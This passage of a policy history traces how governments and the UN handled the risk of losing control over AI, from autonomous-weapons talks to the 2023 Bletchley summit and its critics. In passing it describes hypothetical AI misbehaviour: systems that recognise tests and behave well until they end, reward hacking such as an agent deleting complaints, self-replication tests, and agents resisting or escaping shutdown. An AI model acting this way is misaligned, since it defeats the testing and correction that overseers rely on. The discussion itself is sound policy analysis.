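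Garcia is more concerned about the systems that inform this decision, including early-warning networks and intelligence analysis. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. If an AI system filtered such reports and a president had six minutes to respond to its assessment, the president would still make the decision. Whether the president had meaningful control would depend on whether anyone in Petrov's position could still question the system's output.

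The talks on other weapons missed their most important deadline in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked governments to act by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States were opposed.

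In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text shrank during the last night of talks. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 the experts would only "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. They have until 2028, and the members will then decide whether the result should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

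The dispute was partly about whether the world needed new rules. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied, Jurist reports, that nobody had written those laws with automated targeting in mind. Three days before the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still using Article 36's phrase, urging states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

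On 24 November 2026 Guterres repeated the call for a binding treaty at the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that people "must always retain control over life-and-death decisions" and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone. At the same debate Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, opposed any technology that would put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026). Guterres named AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between countries and companies as three dangers to peace. As in 2014, "control" in these speeches mostly concerns what people choose to delegate.

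### The UN side event of October 2015

While the weapons talks continued, a few officials began to consider the wider argument that a very capable AI system might escape human control. On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke about AI at a side event during the General Assembly, at UN headquarters in New York. Georgia's diplomats had organised the event with UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime and justice. It was mainly about how countries should prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the AI briefing was an addition. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

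The speakers and the organisers described the problem differently. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, wrote that he and Bostrom had come to talk about "how to avoid AI risk". Bostrom placed AI among the threats to humanity's survival and said that all "the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). He argued that people had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but that in this century they would introduce dangers that had never existed before.

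The organisers' key phrase was "mitigating potential future misuse". UNICRI explained that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical or nuclear materials, and its director spoke of a duty to prevent deliberate misuse. This focus made sense for an institute that works on crime, but it turned a warning about systems that nobody controls into one about systems controlled by malicious people.

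Side events take no decisions, and this one led to no resolution, but it helped give the subject a place within the UN. UNICRI (2016) recalled the event in a presentation and described a new centre on AI and robotics in The Hague that would give policymakers better information about risks and benefits.

### The White House report of October 2016

A year later, the Obama administration answered the argument directly in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council's staff had held five public workshops and received 161 written comments. In a covering letter, two senior officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

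*White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a commentary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to control very capable AI, quotes the central passage of the council's report. The council first explained the idea of an intelligence explosion fairly, including its darkest version, which would leave "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. In the council's view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems already in view and fund research on longer-term ones.

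MIRI called the result "very promising". Many researchers still dismissed MIRI's subject, so a government's recommendation to fund such research mattered more to the group than the low priority it was given.

The forecast behind the priority was weaker than it looked. The covering letter's forecast covered the 20 years to 2036, but the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The two are consistent only if those researchers thought human-level AI was very unlikely before 2036 but at least 50% likely by 2040, and there is no obvious reason for them to have thought so.

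President Obama also relied on advance warning. In an interview that MIRI quotes, he said it was prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence, so that future generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Researchers had suggested milestones to the council, such as systems that handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks and methods for applying what a system learns in one field to another. General-purpose language models had largely reached both by the early 2020s, although robots still could not clean a house as well as a person. In 2016, nobody had decided what the government should do when AI reached a milestone.

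### Reports from the British and European parliaments

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* on the same day as the White House report. The committee thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for a young field, but wanted careful study of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once and proposed a standing commission on AI to do it.

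In April 2018 a House of Lords committee report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, recommended five principles for an AI code, the last of which would deny AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The mention of deception is notable because a system that deceives its supervisors can escape correction without using force. The committee nevertheless considered general AI regulation inappropriate at that stage and preferred to leave each industry to existing regulators. It also criticised the British military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which required a machine to understand a commander's higher intentions. Since no machine could do this, the definition allowed Britain to oppose autonomous weapons without ruling out any weapon it might build.

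The European Parliament offers the clearest case of politicians removing a warning during drafting. Delvaux's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a first draft prepared for the legal affairs committee in May, dealt mainly with who should pay when a robot causes damage, but one paragraph briefly repeated Bostrom's argument. In October, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's documents, a proposed amendment would have placed the danger "at some future point". In February, Parliament adopted the final version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), without the warning.

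| | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Possible result | People may be unable to control AI, decide their own future or ensure "the survival of the species" | None given |
| General principle on control | None | People must control intelligent machines "at all times" |
| Research | Short-term checks on "real risks and opportunities" | Work on "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |

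The members therefore deleted the mention of the danger but kept, and even strengthened, the response to it. The final resolution states that people must always control intelligent machines but does not explain why they might fail to. This may have made political sense, because members who thought extinction absurd could still vote for human control and for research.

The practical measures in the European Parliament's resolution suit ordinary machines. Under its model licence, designers should build in "kill switches", and under its code for engineers, users should be able to undo a robot's actions. But the resolution defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to act "independently of external control or influence". A robot that was fully autonomous in this sense could not be under human control at all times, and the members did not explain how designers should choose between autonomy and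 control.

The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a law and had no legal force of its own. The members chose to start with liability "in view of the stage reached" in the technology.

### Human control as a general principle, 2017–2021

Over the next few years, governments included human control in broad statements on AI. In July 2017, China's State Council published a development plan with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In English translation, the council promised to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", and it set a goal of being able to assess and control AI security risks by 2025. Chinese officials had long used the word "controllable" for computer systems that foreign suppliers could not compromise, so the plan is weak evidence that Chinese leaders feared machines that resist human control.

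A Chinese government expert committee issued less ambiguous ethical norms in September 2021. Under these norms, people have the right to shut down an AI system at any time, and developers should keep AI "always under human control". Both provisions concern human control over AI, regardless of who made it. However, the norms do not address the possibility that a system could prevent its own shutdown, which would make the right useless.

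In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. They agreed that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, and that developers should preserve a "capacity for human determination" where appropriate. In 2024, the countries added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

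The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Its key clause, that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", is close to the language of the weapons talks. The recommendation allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, but the choice to do so must remain theirs. This rule suits a hospital that lets software set a patient's drug dose, but it is harder to apply to gradual dependence, because the hospital may hand over many small decisions without ever choosing to hand over control.

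Britain's National AI Strategy, published two months before UNESCO's members voted, was an exception among these texts because it named the cause of the problem. It said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks but pursues goals its makers did not intend. It also noted that this concern was not confined to the fringes of the field. Ministers told officials to assess long-term risks and follow progress in AI more closely, but did not say what findings would lead the government to act. The rest of the strategy was mainly about research, skills and economic growth.

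### Did work on present problems cover the distant one?

These texts ranked problems by several criteria, including the time horizon, which White House officials set at 20 years and the European Parliament left open. The history of arms control gives little reason to think governments can act quickly once a danger is close, which weakens the case for waiting when it is distant. By the World Economic Forum's count, an agreement on biological weapons took 60 years, and the talks on autonomous weapons will have lasted 14 years when the experts' current mandate ends in 2028.

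In comments to the White House that MIRI reprinted, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language "in the absence of any quantifiable risk". Nobody could calculate the probability of losing control to a machine that did not exist, so this rule would have kept the subject off the agenda however large the danger was. It would also have protected governments from having to act on every disaster someone could imagine.

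Officials also favoured problems for which they had evidence. They could count drone accidents and study biased decisions, whereas the case for a superintelligence that resists its operators rested on theory. Finally, many officials asked whether existing rules already helped. The National Science and Technology Council wanted discussions to start from those rules. The Lords committee took the same position two years later, and Russia still held it in Geneva in 2026.

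The White House claim that the same policies would serve in either case made this sorting seem harmless, since work on today's problems would then also protect people from tomorrow's. Several comments that MIRI collected partly support the claim. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, held that losing control of AI was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". Smith argued that the issues in both cases were speed and scale, which governments might need to limit in some settings so that people could keep up. A limit on trading speed, for example, would reduce the danger of a flash crash now and slow a more capable system later.

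The research also overlaps. Bostrom's institute recommended work on "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to its goal. Alex Kozak of Google's research company X wanted the same work for ordinary products, citing cleaning robots that cover up a mess instead of removing it. Solving this problem in robots would also teach engineers something about the complaints agent that deletes complaints.

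Bostrom's institute recommended work on interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist human interference. Companies in 2016 had little commercial reason to pay for this work because their products did not resist interference. The White House could say that its policies covered the distant danger only because they included long-term research. It would have had less reason to fund that research if it had been sure the fears were baseless.

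Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wrote a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued that expecting superintelligence would also change transparency policy. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he objected that the White House recommended transparency about decisions made with AI only for state and local systems that received federal money. Someone who expected superintelligence would want the developers of every advanced system to disclose its purpose and methods, which would have affected private laboratories in 2016.

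The claim is weakest for testing. Andrew Critch of MIRI warned in another comment that researchers usually build a system and see what happens, which works as long as failures are visible and people can repair them. A regulator can check a lending program for bias by comparing 10,000 of its decisions with the right ones, and a larger sample makes the check more accurate. But if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, even a million decisions may reveal no problem. Critch advised borrowing the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

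## From open letters to the Bletchley summit, 2023

### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

When the White House set aside the worry about superintelligence in 2016, it expected human-level AI to take decades and to give plenty of warning. This became harder to believe after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that reached 100 million users in two months. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger language model, GPT-4. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then write, translate and program. According to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from later that year, GPT-4 scored about as well as the median person on calculus questions, while the previous model had scored below most people.

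OpenAI had looked for signs of loss of control before the release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) repeated Bostrom's point that gaining power helps with most goals. It also described how the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, tested whether several early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. In preliminary experiments, the center found them "ineffective" at this. But the center could not train the model further for the task. The version OpenAI released could also handle longer texts and solve harder problems than the ones tested, so the result was weaker evidence about the released version than about the early ones.

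On 22 March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, far more than had signed the institute's 2015 letter, even though the earlier letter had asked only for research.

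The signatories feared propaganda, the loss of jobs and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also thought the race between AI companies was out of control. A company might keep training models it feared, because stopping alone would let competitors overtake it. The signatories therefore wanted a pause that included every important laboratory and that outsiders could verify.

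A company could not have known exactly which training runs to stop under the proposal, because nobody can be sure how powerful a model is until someone has trained and tested it. A limit on computing power would have been easier to check, but it would have weakened over time. According to the British government, better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result roughly every year. After two years, a laboratory could have stayed within a fixed limit while training a model that would have needed four times that limit at the start. Over six months the difference would have been small. No leading company paused.

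### From the extinction statement to a British summit

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed all three as signatories of a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

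Because the sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction, it covers both a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a system that nobody can stop. It also contains no specific demands, so a company head could sign it and continue training models.

The argument had hardly changed since 2015, but the new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world. Bengio had still voiced doubts in 2015. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that worries about AI outsmarting people had grown with the new generation of chatbots. The company heads' signatures are harder to interpret. These executives knew the systems better than almost anyone, but a company can also profit when governments believe its product is extremely powerful, or when new rules burden smaller competitors. Meta's leaders did not sign.

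Britain announced its summit on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the warning that experts had issued "last week". It also ranks Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and argues that leaving the EU allowed the country to act faster. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), Sunak hoped Britain would also host a global AI regulator and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Concern about AI and national ambition were both reasons to hold the summit, and the announcement does not show which mattered more.

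Governments changed their minds between 2016 and 2023 mainly because AI had improved faster than they expected and because famous scientists and company heads were now saying in public that they were worried. No system had escaped its makers' control in those years, and the one prominent test had found GPT-4 incapable of doing so.

### The Security Council debate of July 2023

Britain chaired the UN Security Council in July and used the position to hold the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the meeting one of the "signature events" of the British presidency. Governments understood the danger differently, as their speeches in the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) show.

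António Guterres told the Council that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", apparently referring to the extinction statement published seven weeks earlier. He spent more of his speech on terrorists, criminals and disinformation.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named misuse and unpredictability as the main threats. He compared AI companies to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion" and argued that governments had to learn to test AI systems before they could regulate them. Otherwise, governments would depend on what companies chose to tell them, and companies might shape the rules for their own benefit.

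Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further than any government, telling the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the long term, he said, people "have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He also said that existing AI had no real understanding and was not truly intelligent. This is consistent with his warning, because a system can exploit human weaknesses without understanding what a human is.

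China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted countries to make sure people could "press the pause button at critical moments" and that "risks beyond human control do not occur". His wording clearly refers to people's ability to stop a machine, unlike the word "controllable" in China's 2017 development plan. The American representative, DeLaurentis, spoke about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and repression, but did not mention the possibility of systems escaping control.

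Mozambique proposed negotiating a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Waiting for evidence avoids acting on speculation, but arms treaties have taken decades, and Mozambique did not say what evidence would be enough. Brazil doubted that the Security Council was the right place to address AI, since most AI is civilian, and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. The meeting was a briefing and produced no resolution.

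### How Britain limited the agenda

In September, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* limited the summit to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack or cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems, which people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

The summit was about frontier AI, which the officials defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They also included some specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Because the definition depends on what other models can do, GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and later stopped being one, although it had not become any safer.

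The Bletchley summit's organisers left bias, misinformation and job losses to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. They wanted only about 100 people in the discussion. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations called the event "a missed opportunity".

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), delivered on 26 October, Sunak listed weapons, terrorism and crime first, and brought up loss of control only for "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Half of the summit's official scope went to a risk that its host considered very unlikely. That makes sense if the harm would be large enough, as in the insurance argument that Russell and colleagues had made in 2015.

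### The conditions for losing control

In their more detailed discussion paper of 25 October, British officials covered both the passive and active forms of loss of control, and noted that AI systems could gain influence more easily if people had already handed them a lot of control.

The officials attributed the passive form to economics, saying that organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper than their staff or works at least as well, and later find it costly to remove. The UK government described recommendation algorithms that promote extremist material, and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, as misaligned systems already in use. On this view, some present harms and loss of control have the same cause, even though they were separate on the summit's agenda.

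According to the officials, active loss of control requires a system with both the disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures". The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from an unintended goal. Whether the capabilities are sufficient depends partly on the defences. An agent that can guess weak passwords may take over a small firm's network but fail to break into a bank's. To cause a catastrophe, the system would also need control over something important, such as military or financial systems.

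Models in 2023 showed some early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and their opinions moved towards that side. In simple games of deception, larger models lied more persuasively than smaller ones. No system could replicate by itself, although AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. Most agents got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps.

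The officials called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They reported that many experts considered it very unlikely, while many others feared it could be permanent and catastrophic. Some researchers doubted that anyone could judge such scenarios, and others thought loss of control was the default result of current AI development. The paper gives no figures for how many experts held each view.

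Experts can disagree this widely without being very far apart on any single question. Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance that some future system will have the disposition, a 60% chance that such a system will also have the capabilities, and a 60% chance that it will then gain control of something important. These multiply to about 22%. A colleague who gives 10% at each step gets 0.1%, so a sixfold difference at each step becomes a 216-fold difference in the result. A summit could hardly settle such a dispute, but research on any one of the three conditions might narrow it.

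### Roundtable 3

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications, chaired a discussion called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The discussion's conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that British officials agreed on with the chairs. The other participants did not have to approve the text.

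The summary begins by claiming that existing AI systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed when they had to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. It adds that future models would probably improve in all these respects.

By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some act without waiting for a prompt, and users let them browse the web, send email and make purchases. None of the three reasons still holds for the most capable systems. This does not mean people have lost control of them, but control now depends much more on monitoring, permissions and the goals the systems have learned than it did in 2023, when the systems were weak enough to control easily.

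The participants also thought that even a future system with high cognitive abilities might not make the decisions a person would. Without adequate supervision, it might consider actions its developers had neither expected nor intended, as in the example of the complaints agent that deletes complaints.

On the most disputed question, the summary states that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". But it also states that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. This is a weak claim on its own, since many disasters can't be ruled out, but it matters because of where it places the burden of proof. In 2016 Hagemann had wanted officials to avoid alarming language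 unless someone could quantify the risk, whereas participants at Bletchley treated uncertainty as a reason to act.

Security officials have since come to take the possibility seriously. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke of autonomous AI systems that might one day "evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. He stressed that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

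According to the summary of Roundtable 3, it "may be suitable" to take more substantive action in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause". Meanwhile, people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The idea of a pause had reached a meeting of ministers just over seven months after the open letter, but the summary doesn't include a minimum length or a threshold, as the letter did, or specify which aspects of development a pause would cover. The participants thought that any such measure would need new incentives, and would work only if governments could keep "bad actors" from getting around it.

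The participants were firmer about what to do immediately. They said that some decisions "should not be handed to an AI system" and that society should work out how to avoid relying on AI too much. These are the summary's only points about passive loss of control, and it does not specify which decisions people should keep. The participants also wanted rigorous tests in secure environments and more research into how loss of control could occur.

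Yi Zeng's roundtable on unpredictable advances touched on the same problem, noting that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developers have let anyone download it, which limits what an off switch can achieve. The scientists wanted "non-removable off switches" in models designed to be safe from the start. On the second day, ministers turned to elections, disinformation and the benefits of AI, and their summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not mention loss of control.

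### "Issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was the summit's main diplomatic result. Twenty-eight countries and the EU supported it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but they did not use the words "loss of control".

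| | Roundtable 3 summary | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by | The chair and British officials | 28 countries and the EU |
| Name for the problem | "Loss of human control and oversight" | "Issues of control" |
| Worst outcome | An "existential threat" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Relying too much on AI | Society should avoid it | Not mentioned |
| Response | Testing and research; perhaps restrictions or a pause | Research, testing, transparency and national policies |

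The softer wording brought in many more governments and still included the cause of the problem, which the European Parliament had left out in 2017. At Bletchley, governments that disagreed about much else accepted that an AI system might not do what people intend, and that the result could be catastrophic. Britain's National AI Strategy had made a similar point in 2021.

The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment" is imprecise. It covers both a bank's chatbot that promises a customer an unauthorised refund and an agent that copies itself abroad to avoid a shutdown, although the first costs the bank $50 and the second may be impossible to reverse. A government could therefore honour the declaration by working only on chatbot errors. The phrase also fits passive loss of control badly, because people can become too dependent on a system that does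 exactly what they intended.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where ministers can easily imagine malicious users. The declaration does not mention systems that resist correction or shutdown.

Early responses to the declaration saw both strengths and weaknesses. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than its author had expected. The post noted that the declaration stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover, but welcomed the number and importance of the countries that signed. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raised the more basic difficulty that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". When governments agreed to treat AI's alignment with human intent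 as a concern, researchers could not yet say exactly what it meant or how to test it.

British officials used stronger language when they wrote alone. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but had "a range of views" on which risks should come first.

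### Why China and the United States could both sign

The declaration's signatories resolved to cooperate, build a shared scientific understanding and develop their own policies, but they agreed to no deadlines, inspections or limits on training. They noted twice that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

Zhang had asked for nearly the same thing at the Security Council, where he wanted countries to govern AI in line with "their own national conditions". He had also complained about rich countries forming "exclusive small clubs". Britain wrote in June of working with "likeminded allies", but it later invited China, which addressed part of that complaint. The signatories also promised to work through existing international forums and to help developing countries, as Zhang had asked.

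The United States could sign the Bletchley Declaration without changing its plans. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and the declaration does not create the global regulator that Sunak had hoped for. The declaration endorses a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and mentions human rights, which DeLaurentis had emphasised in July.

The subject itself probably made agreement easier. No government wants an AI system that nobody controls, so China and the United States could both acknowledge the danger without giving up an advantage over each other. A ban on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would deprive armies of something they want. Under a pause, the country that observed it more strictly would have fallen behind, which may be why the idea appears in a chair's summary and not in the declaration. This explanation relies on what the two governments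 said in public, and private bargaining may also have mattered.

Unlike the chairs of the weapons talks in Geneva, Britain also had the advantage of choosing which countries to invite. Russia, which opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at those talks, did not attend the Bletchley summit.

### The first AI safety institutes

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, told the summit that "no one in this room knows for sure" how more computing power would translate into new abilities or harms. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to study the question. Participants also backed a scientific review led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

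The British AI Safety Institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, which had started with £100 million. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, its three functions were to test advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and share information with other countries and organisations. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control, and it aimed to be ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. The institute was not a regulator and could not forbid a release. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a similar institute within NIST, the US government's standards agency, to develop standards for safety, security and testing. She also promised a formal partnership with the British institute.

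This was close to what Clark had recommended in July. Until then, a government that wanted to know whether a model could replicate on its own had to rely on the company or on a non-profit the company had given access. At the summit, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and several governments agreed to develop their own tests. But testing was voluntary, so the institutes still needed the companies' permission to test the models.

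According to the UK government's record, some participants wanted to go further. They suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, begin testing during training, and limit how often a system may "fail or surprise". They also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The switch would have to work even if the system acted to disable it, and operators would have to be able to manage without the system after shutting it off. The participants left these proposals for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

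## Whether loss of control distracts from present harms

### The critics at Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers among those who signed. The signatories objected that the summit was a closed event about speculative dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

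The signatories wrote about workers who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people under biometric surveillance. These harms are already happening, and a worker dismissed by an algorithm can give a court the date, the employer and the lost wages. The summit's own organisers, by contrast, called loss of control hypothetical. If ministers have limited time for AI, the time they spend on loss of control leaves less for the documented harms.

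The critics also complained about who was invited. Kate Bell of the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, said that working people had no part in the discussions. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that the government was letting companies that profit from AI set the country's agenda. Discussing more topics would not have met these complaints, because the guests would have been the same.

The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The White House had made a similar claim in 2016 to justify leaving policy almost unchanged, whereas the signatories wanted governments to do much more.

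Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made part of their argument in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about a father jailed by police after a biased face-recognition match. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risks, including those to individuals as well as to humanity.

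Harris's examples of threats to humanity were cyberattacks and biological weapons, both forms of misuse. She did not mention loss of control, although it was half of the summit's official scope. Her speech therefore widened the meaning of AI safety to include present harms but left out the danger that the critics thought was receiving too much attention.

The dispute also arose at the summit itself. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired Roundtable 4, on the integration of frontier AI into society. Its summary, in the UK government's record, describes known societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Roundtable 3 had found only that nobody could rule out an existential threat from future systems. Participants in Roundtable 4 wanted governments to clarify how existing law on privacy, liability and intellectual property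 applies to AI. They also wanted tests that continue after release and cover whole workflows. At a benefits office, for example, testers would check both whether an AI summary of a claim is accurate and whether officials who read the summary wrongly reject more claims.

Roundtable 4 and Harris both used "existential" for threats to something other than humanity's survival. This usage conveys how serious the harms are to the people who suffer them, but it obscures the fact that these harms, unlike extinction, may be reversible. An insurer can restore a patient's cover, and a country that loses its democracy may regain it after 20 years.

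Discussion at Bletchley included present harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of comments made at preparatory events, reports broad agreement that the frontier risks on the agenda were real, but also concerns about bias, disinformation and jobs. After the summit, a commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* thought the programme had left plenty of room for discussion, despite earlier fears that it would be too narrow.

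A House of Lords committee concluded in early 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the committee's view and adds an objection on behalf of poorer countries. It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but raises the question of whose livelihoods are at stake when rich countries rank that risk first. Kenya, for example, had already suffered from misinformation campaigns before large language models appeared.

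### Whether the fear suits the companies

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, makes the most detailed argument about company interests. In its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a warning about superintelligence does not threaten a company's profits. If AI remains controllable, business continues, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. A ban on chatbots that manipulate lonely users, by contrast, would reduce revenue immediately. A company can therefore look responsible by paying for research on distant dangers while still avoiding accountability for what its products do now.

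*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For the argument to hold, talk of existential risk must increase hype and investment, which must in turn draw attention away from present harms. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. More investment could even make regulators look harder at existing products. Executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract lawmakers, but they have reason to do this whether or not anyone talks about extinction. Companies also show strong concern about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands.

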